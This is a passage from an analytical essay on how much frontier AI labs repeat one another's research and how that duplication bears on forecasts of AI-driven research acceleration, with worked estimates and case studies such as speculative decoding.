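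The designs differ in their details, however. In *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026) compared attention, the mechanism that lets a model draw on earlier parts of a text, across 59 releases from 14 model families, along with 11 of the best open-weight models. They described the pattern as "Diversification Rather Than Convergence". Some models keep a separate record of every earlier word, some consult only a selection, and some compress the text into a running summary. Many combine these methods in different layers.

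Labs have also disagreed about how to design mixture-of-experts models, which activate only part of the network for each word. *LLM Architecture Evolution* (2025) contrasts DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, which have hundreds of small experts, with Llama 4, Grok 2.5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, which have fewer, larger ones.

The labs thus appear to take the same approach to the largest questions and different approaches to many smaller ones. This is nearly the opposite of what Nelson's analysis implies they should do, since he thought parallel projects were most worthwhile when the advance sought was large and the best approach very uncertain. Five labs may in effect be making several separate attempts to improve the attention mechanism but little more than one to find an alternative to the transformer.

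Even this is uncertain, because most of the evidence comes from open-weight models, and the leading closed labs disclose little about their designs. Released models also show only the ideas that labs kept, so two labs with the same design may have tried very different ideas first, or one may have copied the other. Kimi K2's architecture, for example, is like DeepSeek's because Kimi's team built on DeepSeek's work instead of repeating it. According to ByteByteGo's *The Architecture Behind Open-Source LLMs*, the team openly started from DeepSeek's architecture, then invented a new optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a model during training) to solve a problem that arose at larger scale.

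Secrecy could even make the labs' choices of research approach more independent. A lab that cannot see its rivals' results may repeat their failures, but it also cannot follow them into whatever currently looks best.

### What would show that the bets are independent

The best evidence would be the labs' own records of what they tried, including the failures. An auditor could list problems that several labs worked on and count how many labs solved each one before hearing of a rival's solution. If five labs each had a 30% chance of solving a problem and made independent bets, all five would succeed on only about 0.2% of problems and all five would fail on 17%. If they all made the same bet on half the problems, all five would succeed on about 15% and all fail on 43%. A few dozen problems might be enough to tell these cases apart.

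The auditor would have to compare problems of similar difficulty. Otherwise, easy problems that everyone solves and hard ones that nobody solves would make independent labs look as if they had made the same bets.

Without such records, outsiders can look at models released so close together that their developers had no time to react to one another. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) describes ten releases from nine developers between January 27 and February 17, 2026. If several of these models shared a new feature, their developers could not have copied it from another finished model in the group, but they could have taken it from the same earlier paper. Shared features with no published source would therefore be the best evidence of independent discovery.

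## The view that labs draw on one shared pool of findings

A lab stops repeating a rival's research once it learns the result. Those who think the labs share one pool of findings expect this to happen early, because findings spread between labs through papers, released models, job changes and products. If they spread fast enough, five secretive labs make progress almost as if they were one, and counting all their researchers gives a roughly correct measure of their combined research effort.

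### How delay leads to duplication

Suppose a rival would take 24 months on average to make a finding by itself, with the same chance of success every day. If the finding reaches the rival after T months, the chance that the rival has already made it is:

Chance of a repeat = 1 − exp(−T/24)

where exp is the exponential function. The chance is about 15% for a 4-month delay and 39% for a 12-month delay.

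With five labs, four rivals might repeat each finding. At a 4-month delay, a 15% chance for each rival gives about 0.6 repeats per finding, so the duplicated share is 0.6 / 1.6, or 38%. The table gives other cases. The 24-month figure is invented, and the last column replaces it with 6 months, which might suit a popular problem that every lab expects to solve soon.

| Delay (months) | Chance that one rival repeats the finding | Duplicated share with five labs | Chance of a repeat if a rival needs only 6 months |
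|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 14% | 15% |
| 4 | 15% | 38% | 49% |
| 8 | 28% | 53% | 74% |
| 12 | 39% | 61% | 86% |
| 24 | 63% | 72% | 98% |

If all five labs are looking for the same things, findings have to spread within weeks for the labs to work like one team. If only one rival is looking for the same things, the duplicated share is just 13% with a 4-month delay.

The delay matters only relative to the speed of research. If AI systems made research six times as fast and findings spread no faster, a 4-month delay would cause as much duplication as a 24-month delay does now.

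The delay also starts when a lab makes the finding, which may be long before it releases a model. If a lab discovers a training method in January, releases a model that uses it in July, and a rival matches that model in November, the method may have taken up to ten months to spread. The chance of a repeat would then be as high as 34%, even though the models came out only four months apart.

### Papers

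Labs once shared findings mainly through papers. According to The Logic, US technology firms hired many academic computer scientists in the mid-2010s but let them keep publishing. Google researchers published the transformer in June 2017, and OpenAI built on it without having to reinvent it.

Labs have since become more secretive. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) dates the change to GPT-3, the language model OpenAI announced in 2020, after which OpenAI and much of the industry kept their models' weights and training procedures private. The trend has continued since 2023. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* reports that in the 2025 edition of an index of how much AI companies disclose, Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18. Among the six companies scored every year, OpenAI fell from second in 2023 to second-to-last in 2025. Meta published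 no technical report for Llama 4, its flagship model.

Conference records also show a decline, but it began earlier. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) counted empirical papers at five AI conferences and found that the share with at least one industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and had fallen notably by 2024. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that the industry-funded share of papers at top AI conferences fell after 2020, but suggests that cost cutting and a move to online preprints may be partly responsible. Because these declines began before 2023, the recent turn to secrecy cannot fully explain them. Paper counts also do not measure importance, and a lab could publish hundreds of minor results while holding back the few its rivals most want.

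Those who believe in a shared pool can reply that a late paper still helps. Google DeepMind reportedly holds back strategic papers for six months. A rival that needs 24 months on average to make the same finding would have a 22% chance of repeating the work in that time. If the paper never appeared and the finding did not get out another way, the rival would eventually have to make the finding itself or do without it. Academic papers also reach every lab at once, although a count of the labs' researchers leaves out the academics who wrote them.

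### Open-weight models

When a developer releases a model's weights, rivals can study its exact design and run their own tests on it, but they still can't see the training data or the failed experiments. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* reports that the number of open-weight models and the number of developers releasing them have both grown faster since 2023 than the same counts for closed models. Labs have therefore had more of their rivals' models to study in this way, even while they were publishing less.

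Most of the findings that spread through publication come from open developers. OpenAI can read what DeepSeek publishes, but OpenAI's findings reach DeepSeek only by other routes. If an open developer rediscovers something that a closed lab has kept secret and then releases it, the work has been duplicated once, but no other lab has to repeat it.

### Staff who change employers

Researchers who change jobs can bring unpublished knowledge with them, including which experiments failed. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) reviews earlier research that found firms gained technical know-how by hiring engineers from knowledgeable employers, and that restrictions on job changes affected how well firms absorbed outside knowledge. That research covers inventors and engineers in general, not staff at frontier labs.

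Frontier labs seem well suited to this kind of spread. *Pathways to AGI* (2026), which maps the people and organizations behind large language models, describes the network as small and dense. It traces the intellectual lineage of nearly every important frontier model through OpenAI, which drew its early talent mainly from Google Brain. But a map of who worked where does not show what people told their new colleagues, or how much of it those colleagues already knew.

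Job changes also come at irregular times, so the delay is unpredictable. If a finding takes 12 months on average to reach a rival, but is equally likely to arrive on any day, the chance that the rival makes the finding independently before then is 12 / (12 + 24), or 33%. This is slightly lower than the 39% for a fixed 12-month delay, because some findings reach the rival almost immediately.

### Training on a rival's outputs

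A lab can also have a rival's model answer large numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers. AI developers loosely call this distillation. Epoch AI's essay *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) treats it as the most promising way for labs with less computing power to narrow the gap with the leaders. Anthropic has accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on the outputs of its Claude models.

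Distillation doesn't need much data. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), to distill its R1 model into smaller ones. Based on the accusation against MiniMax, Epoch estimates that the company may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude. On a test drawn from a mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8%. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, but one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%.

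Epoch tentatively guesses that distillation can reduce the computing power needed severalfold, but not tenfold. The evidence is thin, and the savings vary greatly from test to test. Distilled models may do better on the benchmarks their developers aimed at than on other tasks, and leading labs can withhold their best models from the public. Followers probably still have to run their own large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

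Distillation spreads abilities but not the research behind them. A lab can train a model to solve problems the way Claude does without learning how Anthropic taught Claude to solve them. This saves the lab some research now, but it may have to discover Anthropic's method later if it wants to improve on it.

### Knowing that something works

As with the transistor, just knowing that one lab has succeeded can help its rivals. Epoch compares this to the four-minute mile and gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team that knew the main features of AlphaFold 2's design, but not its exact architecture or training methods, built RoseTTAFold within seven months. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on an accuracy measure on which AlphaFold 2 scored about 90%, and by Epoch's rough estimate it took about half as much computing power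 to train. Several labs likewise produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first.

The RoseTTAFold team still had to work out many details that DeepMind already knew. News of a success can also increase duplication for a time. Perhaps one or two rivals are working on a problem before the announcement, but afterward all of them put people on it, and those people may repeat one another's work as well as the leader's.

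### How far followers lag behind

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Epoch combines many benchmark results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from January 1 to May 28, Epoch took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date when the best closed model was not significantly better. The gap in scores averaged 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

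The four-month average lag depends on a generous definition of catching up. Epoch counted an open model as level with a closed one if the open model came out ahead in at least 5% of the simulations representing uncertainty in the scores. If Epoch had required the open model's estimated score to be higher, the average lag would have been six months.

The type of benchmark makes a bigger difference. *How far behind are open models*, an online analysis of 17 benchmarks, measured how long open models took to match closed models' scores. The lag was roughly four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot easily see. Open developers may be training their models to do well on the public tests. Faulty hosting may instead explain some of the gap on private tests, since evaluators often run open models through outside companies to keep the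 questions secret.

The lag also seems to have grown. Epoch earlier estimated it at three months for January 2023 to October 2025, and the analysis of 17 benchmarks found that it had grown since January 2025. Findings may be spreading more slowly as labs publish less, but a growing shortage of computing power among open developers could also increase the lag.

The leading closed labs are much closer to one another. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Meta's Muse Spark and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 came out between February 19 and April 16, 2026. Epoch's scores for them are within about 1.5 points of one another, a smaller gap than the uncertainty in any one score.

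### Copied or rediscovered

A short lag between labs does not show that findings spread quickly. If a follower matches the leader's model after four months, it may have copied everything that mattered and repeated almost no research, or it may have made every finding again itself while running four months behind. The benchmark scores would look the same either way. The two labs' scores would also be close if they had simply bought similar amounts of computing power.

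Epoch uses three months as an example of how long a new training run might take. If a run takes that long, a follower that matches a model four months after its release had only one month to learn what was new, test it and start training. If the follower used the same findings, it probably had them before the release, either because they had leaked or because it had discovered them itself. It could also have caught up without learning the findings, through distillation or other changes late in training, which take less time.

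Research spending may be better evidence. If followers could copy most of what they needed, they would run few experiments and put nearly all their computing power into training and serving models. Epoch found that MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers, use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs. This counts against the idea that they can simply take their findings from a shared pool. But some of those experiments may be original work or tests of how a borrowed method performs on their own systems.

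Epoch doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold shortage of computing power. In 2025, Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Researchers move between rich and poor labs in both directions, and the rich labs can copy the poor ones too, so copying gives the poor labs little relative advantage. Epoch also cites a study in which a 10% rise in research by firms with similar technology raised a firm's market value by 2% to 3%. That suggests a limited benefit, though market value is a loose measure of research progress.

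This argument is about whether followers can overtake the leaders. If leaders and followers copied each other, the gap between them would close very little, but both would still avoid repeating each other's work, as expected if labs draw on one shared pool of findings.

### How much progress the labs share

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate progress that developers share from advantages that belong to one company. They collected scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Their regression has this form:

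Log-odds of the score = constant + b × log₁₀(training compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The log-odds of a score are the logarithm of the ratio of correct to wrong answers. The coefficient b measures how much extra computing power raises scores. The period effect captures what models released in the same period have in common, with three periods of about nine months each. The developer effect is how much better or worse one company's models score than others from the same period with the same computing power.

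Training a model with ten times the compute raises the log-odds of its score by 0.79, enough to lift the score from 30% to about 49%. Computing power accounts for 32% of the differences in performance among all 809 models, company-specific advantages for 14% and shared progress for about 7%. The remaining 47% is specific to individual models. In the smaller samples that Mertens and colleagues tried, shared progress never accounted for more than 10% of the differences, while the company share reached 34% in one sample.

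The figure for shared progress measures how far release dates explain differences between models. An improvement that every developer adopts at the same time creates no difference between models released together, so the low figure does not mean that little was shared. Over the whole period, shared progress had the same effect as multiplying computing power by about 7.5. Mertens and colleagues get this number by dividing the effect of the last period by b and raising 10 to the result: 10^(0.692/0.789) ≈ 7.5.

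Company advantages can be larger than that. DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its computing power as small developers did, and Microsoft got about 60 times as much. Models from the same company also differ greatly in efficiency. After allowing for developer and release period, a model at the 90th percentile used its computing power 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th.

At the frontier, scale mattered far more than shared or company-specific progress. The top model in the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30%. The top model in the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 85% and used about 5,000 times as much training compute. In log-odds, scale added 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and company-specific progress 0.3, while the remainder subtracted 1.3 because GPT-4.5 was inefficient by OpenAI's standards. Shared and company-specific progress mattered more for small models. Among major developers,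 the compute needed to score 15% fell 50-fold, and the two kinds of progress contributed about equally.

Mertens and colleagues conclude that technology may spread more slowly than people often assume. Their results fit that conclusion but don't rule out labs' findings spreading quickly, because the developer effect is an average over two and a half years. A company whose secrets all leaked within six months would still show a steady advantage if it kept finding new ones.

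The figure for shared progress has the opposite problem, because it depends only on release dates. The regression would count a trick as shared progress whether ten developers discovered it independently or one discovered it and nine copied it. The 7.5-fold gain therefore doesn't measure how much research the labs duplicated.

The data are also weakest for the labs that matter most here. The estimates put OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at roughly 9 to 13 times the efficiency of small developers. These figures are close enough to fit the idea of a shared pool, but their margins of error are so wide that none of the three labs differs significantly from the small developers. The training figures for large closed models are an outside website's estimates. Excluding those models doesn't change the general pattern, but it removes much of the evidence about secretive labs.

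Most models in the sample are open-weight, and 770 entries on the public leaderboard that supplied most of the data are built on 211 base models. Much of the sharing is therefore direct reuse, which closed labs do not allow. The sample also leaves out reasoning models.

### Legal limits on sharing

Labs could eliminate the delay by agreeing to share their findings, but US competition law makes such agreements risky. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) explains that the Sherman Act bans agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts normally condemn agreements to fix prices, restrict output or divide up markets without considering their benefits. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits against the harm to competition.

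Labs would risk breaking the law if they tried to avoid duplication by dividing up their customers. Felstead gives the example of two labs agreeing that one will build products for businesses and the other for consumers, which would be an illegal division of the market. Sharing technical results is safer, but exchanges that reveal release dates or pricing plans could also help labs collude.

Antitrust law treats joint research more leniently. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993, courts must apply the rule of reason to research joint ventures, and partners that notify the government can limit any damages to the actual harm instead of triple that amount. The law does not protect deals to divide markets or unnecessary exchanges of information about prices and costs.

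Federal guidelines from 2000 also presumed that a research collaboration was lawful if at least three other independent research efforts could take its place. With five comparable labs, this rule would have let two of them pool their findings, but not three. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. Felstead thinks they would have been of little use to frontier labs anyway, but proposes new ones that explicitly protect safety research.

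Felstead expects courts to uphold most cooperation on safety. He sees uncertainty as the main obstacle, because even a lab that expects to win may not want to risk an investigation or a private lawsuit. Labs can already cooperate in some ways, as when OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models in 2025. But Felstead's argument rests on the benefits of safer AI, and a deal to pool capability research would have to rely on other benefits, such as lower costs or faster innovation.

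Those who believe in a shared pool can answer that findings spread without a formal agreement between labs. A lab can read its rivals' papers, study their released models and hire their former staff. These channels work much less well for failed experiments. Without an agreement, a lab would mostly have to learn about those from people who had worked for its rivals.

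## The view that forecasts already account for duplication

Defenders of existing forecasts argue that, even if labs have been unknowingly repeating each other's failed experiments for years, lowering the number of researchers in a forecast to allow for this would count the loss twice. Forecasters estimate how much progress research brings from past years' results, which would already reflect any duplication in those years.

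### Why a constant duplicated share cancels out

If software has improved at a steady rate, the growth in research input must have exactly offset the growing difficulty of finding improvements. With g_A and g_I as the yearly growth rates of software quality (A) and research input (I), the growth equation then gives:

λ × g_I = β × g_A, and therefore r = λ / β = g_A / g_I

Erdil and colleagues call this division the "naive" method and expect it to give only rough estimates, but it makes the effect of duplication easy to see.

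Forethought gives a simple example that covers all algorithms, not only those used in AI. On problems with large datasets, the median type of algorithm became 28% more efficient each year. The numbers of US programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year between 1970 and 2014. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an r of about 4, an estimate Forethought advises readers to treat with particular caution.

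Suppose programmers in both 1970 and 2014 spent half their time on work someone else had already done. The effective workforce was then half the headcount in both years. But it still grew by 7% a year, so r is unchanged at 4.

More generally, let M be the research input that a forecaster measures and u the share of it that does not repeat other work. Effective input is u × M, which grows at the rate of M plus the rate of u:

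r = g_A / (g_M + g_u)

If u is constant, g_u is zero, so r is the same whether labs repeat 10% or 80% of their work.

Steady duplication slows progress, but forecasters capture this through θ, the constant in the growth equation. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation might affect the economy, sets θ so that the equation matches current progress, with software improving by 70% a year on annual research spending of $5 billion. If labs waste half of that money on duplicated work, θ is lower than it would otherwise be, and the equation still gives the right pace.

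Other errors in measuring research input cancel in the same way. Forethought makes this argument about computer chips, which have benefited from discoveries in other fields. Leaving out those fields distorts r only if their research grew at a different rate from chip research.

### Estimates based on published research

For AI software, Forethought relies mostly on estimates by Epoch AI. Between 2012 and 2022, the computing power needed to train an image recognition system to a given standard halved about every nine months. Epoch measured research input by counting the people who published on both computer vision and deep learning. Its central estimate of r was 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. For other kinds of software, the central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data game-playing systems need to learn, and 3.5 for programs that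 solve logic problems.

Forethought thinks r for AI may be higher than these estimates, which leave out new capabilities and improvements made after a model's initial training. Each of these might double r. Its best guess is therefore about 1 to 4, which it lowers to about 0.5 to 2 if the supply of hardware stops growing.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, applied a similar method to language models, using the number of papers on language processing and deep learning as the research input. They also made new estimates for computer vision and reinforcement learning. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the central estimates of r across the three fields range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% interval for language models is 1.1 to 3.2. The intervals for the other two fields, 0.7 to 2.1 and 0.4 to 2.7,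 include values well below 1.

Counting papers includes some duplication, because two teams that publish the same finding add two papers to the total. Counting authors, which is how Chan and colleagues describe the measure, has the same effect. Neither count includes work that labs keep secret. This does not bias the estimates of r if secret research has grown at the same rate as published research. But the industry's share of conference papers has fallen since its peak between 2018 and 2021, while the leading labs have expanded rapidly. Total research has therefore probably grown faster than the number of papers, so r may be lower than these estimates suggest.

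### An estimate based on OpenAI's growth

Ho and Whitfill's second method avoids papers. It measures research input by OpenAI's staff and computing power from 2022 to 2025, and assumes that software has improved at a constant rate. They use these yearly growth rates, expressed as natural logarithms:

- Computing power grew by 1.3, which means that it multiplied by about 3.7 each year.
- Staff grew by 0.85, or a factor of about 2.3.
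- Software efficiency grew by 1.1, or a factor of about 3.

They combine the first two by giving computing power a weight of 0.67 and staff the rest. If markets are competitive, each input's share of the research budget should match its contribution to research. In 2024, OpenAI budgeted $1 billion for research computing and $700 million for salaries, which gives computing a share of 59%. Counting only research staff, and including their equity and a broader set of research costs, raises it to about 75%. The weight of 0.67 is the midpoint. Together, these figures give:

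r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

This is about half the central estimate that Ho and Whitfill got for language models by counting papers, and it is just below 1, the threshold above which progress accelerates.

Because r is so close to the threshold, a change in duplication could matter. Suppose the non-repeating share of research fell from 80% to 60% over three years, and that repeats waste both staff time and computing power. The share would then have shrunk by about 0.10 a year in logarithms, so effective input would have grown by 1.06 a year instead of the measured 1.15. Dividing 1.1 by 1.06 gives an r of 1.04, just above the threshold. The table shows other invented cases.

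| Non-repeating share at the start and after three years | Yearly growth of effective input (log) | r |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, then 80% | 1.25 | 0.88 |
| No change, at any level | 1.15 | 0.96 |
| 80%, then 60% | 1.06 | 1.04 |
| 80%, then 40% | 0.92 | 1.20 |

Crossing the threshold by so little would not change much for several years. By Forethought's method, once AI systems do all the research, each doubling of software quality would take about 3% longer than the last if r were 0.96 and about 3% less time if it were 1.04.

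The correction is also small compared with the uncertainty about software progress itself. Forethought cites an Epoch estimate that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard halved every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. Using the ends of that interval in the calculation instead of 1.1 gives r values from about 0.5 to 1.4. For duplication alone to raise r from 0.96 to 1.4, the non-repeating share would have had to fall from 80% to about 25% in three years.

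Even if the share did fall from 80% to 60%, 1.04 is not necessarily the right number for a forecast. If duplication rose because the field was growing, and would keep rising as more researchers joined, a forecaster using the measured input would be right to use 0.96, because that figure already includes the extra duplication that comes with growth. The higher figure applies only if future researchers would add to the workforce without raising the duplicated share.

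### OpenAI as a stand-in for the field

The calculation assumes that research input across the whole field grew as fast as it did at OpenAI, but the field grew faster if new labs joined. Suppose the number of labs rose from three to five over three years, and each was as large as OpenAI and grew at the same rate. The field's total input would have grown by 1.32 a year instead of 1.15, and r would be 0.83.

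However, some of the new labs' work would be repeats. In the earlier model, where each lab has a 30% chance of making any given finding, going from three labs to five increases the number of labs by 67% but the number of different findings by only 27%. Correcting for this raises r from 0.83 to 0.89, which is still below the original 0.96. So a forecaster who looked only at OpenAI may have set r too high even if adding labs increases the duplicated share.

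Ho and Whitfill give more attention to research done outside the area they measured. Language models use residual connections, which pass information past some layers of a neural network and owe much to work in computer vision. A count of papers on language would leave out that work, and a count of OpenAI's staff leaves out the academic research that OpenAI builds on.

They suspect that this makes their estimates of r too low, because academia's staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly than the labs'. If academics supplied 30% of all relevant research and their input grew by 0.5 a year, total input would have grown by about 0.96 a year, and r would be 1.15. These numbers are invented, but the adjustment is larger than the one for a fall in the non-repeating share from 80% to 60%.

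There are reasons to count less research. Ho and Whitfill note that academic ideas may be less useful to frontier labs, because nobody knows whether they will work at the labs' scale. Academics may also be rediscovering things that the labs have kept to themselves, in which case counting their ideas in full would count some discoveries twice. Chan and colleagues warn that counting too many fields is as much of a problem as counting too few, unless all of them grow at the same rate.

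### If computing power stops growing

In all these estimates, researchers had more computing power each year, but AI systems that took over research might multiply the workforce much faster than anyone could build data centers. Ho and Whitfill consider a case in which research input is proportional to K^0.67 × L^0.33, where K is experiment compute and L is labor. If K is fixed, doubling L raises research input by only about 26%, and the returns that matter for acceleration are 0.33r.

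This cuts every estimate by about two-thirds: 0.96 becomes 0.32, 1.04 becomes 0.35, and the 1.9 from counting papers becomes about 0.6. On this assumption, progress would not accelerate on its own in any of these cases, and a moderate error about duplication would not change that. If experiments need more computing power no matter how much labor is available, no value of r would be high enough for progress to accelerate on its own.

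Chan and colleagues call the evidence on computing power mixed. Some improvements work best at large scale. The transformer, for example, brings large gains in big training runs but fairly small gains in small ones, so past progress that looks like better software may partly reflect more computing power. But labs can sometimes learn about large models from small ones. Forethought points out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. More efficient software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so researchers could run more experiments on the same chips.

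A model fitted to past progress may not account for everything that affects future progress. The historical record reflects both the progress gained from growing computing power and the progress lost to duplicated research, so a forecaster who assumes that either will change has to adjust for it separately.

### Why r is not enough

A forecast can also have the right r and still give the wrong speed, because the cancellation argument applies only to the ratio of λ to β, not to λ itself.

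Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for the three areas of AI and get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. A λ above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace, but Chan and colleagues name duplicated effort as one reason to expect less than a doubling. Ho and Whitfill consider a λ this high unrealistic. They say the data are too limited to estimate λ and β separately, and hope that the ratio of the two is still reasonably accurate.

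*GATE* uses a similar ratio with very different exponents. It starts with an r of about 1.25, based on the work of Erdil and colleagues, and a λ of 0.4, which together imply a β of 0.32. Despite the similar r, a tenfold increase in researchers would at first make progress about 2.5 times as fast with this λ and about 25 times as fast with a λ of 1.40.

The difference also affects how quickly progress accelerates afterward. Chan and colleagues assume that AI systems do all the research, that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to software quality, and that neither computing power nor data limits progress. The growth rate of quality is then proportional to A^(λ − β). With their exponents, each doubling of quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months.

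With the same r but a λ of 0.4, β would be about 0.29, and each doubling would take about 93% as long as the last. A tenfold speedup would then take about four and a half years. Duplication is one cause of a low λ, so forecasters who say that r already includes it have dealt with only part of the problem and still have to choose λ.

### What has to stay constant

The ratio itself is right only if the share of research that doesn't repeat other work was steady during the years forecasters used to estimate the ratio. There is no direct evidence on this, but several recent trends in AI suggest that the share has changed.

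The clearest of them is the turn to secrecy since 2023. Suppose, as in the earlier calculation with five labs, that a rival would take 24 months on average to make a finding by itself. If the time a finding takes to spread rose from 4 months to 8 over three years, the non-repeating share would fall from 62% to 47%. This would raise r from 0.96 to 1.04, the same increase as in the illustration that starts at 80%. Slower publication would move OpenAI's figure above the threshold, but the effect would be too small to matter if computing power is scarce.

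If research sped up but findings took as long as before to spread, the effect would be the same as that of slower publication. Research may not have sped up yet. Ho and Whitfill read the evidence as consistent with steady software progress, though they call that evidence weak and suspect that reasoning models may have sped up progress.

Other trends may have reduced duplication by offsetting some of the decline in publishing. The number of open-weight models has grown, and staff may also be moving between labs more often.

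Some newer forecasts also rely less on the historical relationship between research and progress. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask how much more productive each gain in AI capabilities makes AI research. In their model, progress can keep accelerating without more human researchers or computing power if a one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index makes research at least 15% more productive. Using reports of how much AI helps engineers, they roughly estimate that the figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, though they think it has been rising.

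Reports from engineers cannot include the loss from duplication between labs, because an engineer who works faster cannot know whether a rival has already done the same work. In the model with five labs, where each lab has a 30% chance of making each finding, raising every lab's output by 9% increases the number of different findings by less than 4%. The loss would be smaller if better AI also brought new findings within reach, since the model fixes the number of possible findings at 100. But in a forecast of this kind, the forecaster has to estimate duplication rather than rely on past data to include it.

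Cunningham and colleagues also list the data they would most like AI companies to release: how fast algorithms are improving inside the labs, how the labs divide research spending among staff, data and different uses of computing power, and how much AI systems contribute to research. The first two would replace the roughest numbers in the calculation for OpenAI. None of this data would show whether another lab had already made the same discovery.

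## How often AI labs have made the same discovery separately

Papers and product announcements give some evidence on whether labs make the same discoveries. When two labs report similar results close together, the later one may have arrived there in any of these ways:

- **Independent discovery:** It didn't know that anyone else had succeeded, so it repeated the work in full.
- **Prompted discovery:** It knew that a rival had succeeded but not how, so it repeated some of the work and avoided some dead ends.
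- **Copying:** It learned the method from the rival and repeated little except the tests needed to make the method work on its own systems.

The table applies these labels to five cases from 2022 to 2026.

| What the labs did | Labs and dates | Most likely route |
|---|---|---|
| Sped up text generation with a small helper model | Google Research, November 2022; DeepMind, February 2023 | Independent |
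| Made long texts cheaper to process by reading only parts of them | DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, two days apart in February 2025 | Independent, with earlier research in common |
| Trained models to reason by trial and error | OpenAI, September 2024; DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, January 2025 | Prompted by OpenAI's success |
| Reached gold-medal level at the mathematics olympiad | OpenAI and Google DeepMind, two days apart in July 2025 | Unclear |
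| Stored short phrases in a large lookup table | DeepSeek, January 2026; Alibaba's Qwen team, August 2026 | Copying, with credit |

### Speculative decoding

The best-documented case of AI labs making the same discovery separately is speculative decoding. A language model normally writes one token at a time, and for each token the chips must read the whole model from memory. The reading takes longer than the arithmetic, so much of the computing power sits idle. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks the whole draft in about the time it needs to write one token. When the draft is good, the large model produces several tokens in one step.

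The hard part is doing this without changing what the large model would have written. Let p and q be the probabilities that the large and small models assign to a token. The method keeps each drafted token with probability min(1, p/q). If it rejects a token, it discards the rest of the draft and samples a replacement for that token with probability proportional to max(0, p − q).

Suppose the large model would write "cat" 60% of the time and "dog" 40%, while the small model would write "cat" 80% of the time and "dog" 20%. The rule keeps three out of four of the small model's "cat" drafts, so "cat" appears 60% of the time. Every rejected "cat" becomes "dog", which raises "dog" from 20% to 40%. The final text therefore has the same 60–40 split as the large model.

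Leviathan, Kalman and Matias of Google Research published this rule in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (2022). Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind published it about two months later, with the letters p and q swapped, in *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling* (2023). They knew of the Google paper by then, and wrote that they had done their own work "concurrently and independently" and that "the core underlying idea is the same". Leviathan and colleagues call the DeepMind work "an independent implementation" in a later version of their paper.

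The two teams had much the same idea but ran different experiments. Leviathan and colleagues used T5-XXL, a model with 11 billion parameters, on a single chip. They used existing small models as drafters, and the best of these made generation 2.3 to 3.4 times as fast. Chen and colleagues used Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, across 16 chips. They trained a new drafting model and got speedups of 1.9 to 2.5 times. The second paper showed that the method also works on a much larger model spread over many chips. Neither team published the cost of its research.

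The Google and DeepMind teams both cite a 2018 method in which a model drafts several tokens and then checks them. That method works only if the model always picks the most likely token. *Speculative Decoding*, by another group, first appeared in March 2022 and used a separate drafting model. Google and DeepMind added a rule that also works when the model chooses its words at random, as chatbots usually do. It isn't very surprising that they took the same next step, since both started from the same earlier research and faced the same bottleneck.

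Google Research and DeepMind repeated each other's work even though Alphabet owned both. Merging today's frontier labs would therefore not necessarily end duplication, since teams within one company can also fail to learn what the others are doing.

### Sparse attention

In a standard transformer, attention compares each token with every earlier one, so a text ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many comparisons. On February 16, 2025, DeepSeek posted *Native Sparse Attention*, which describes a method that needs less computation. Two days later, Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, posted its own method, Mixture of Block Attention (MoBA).

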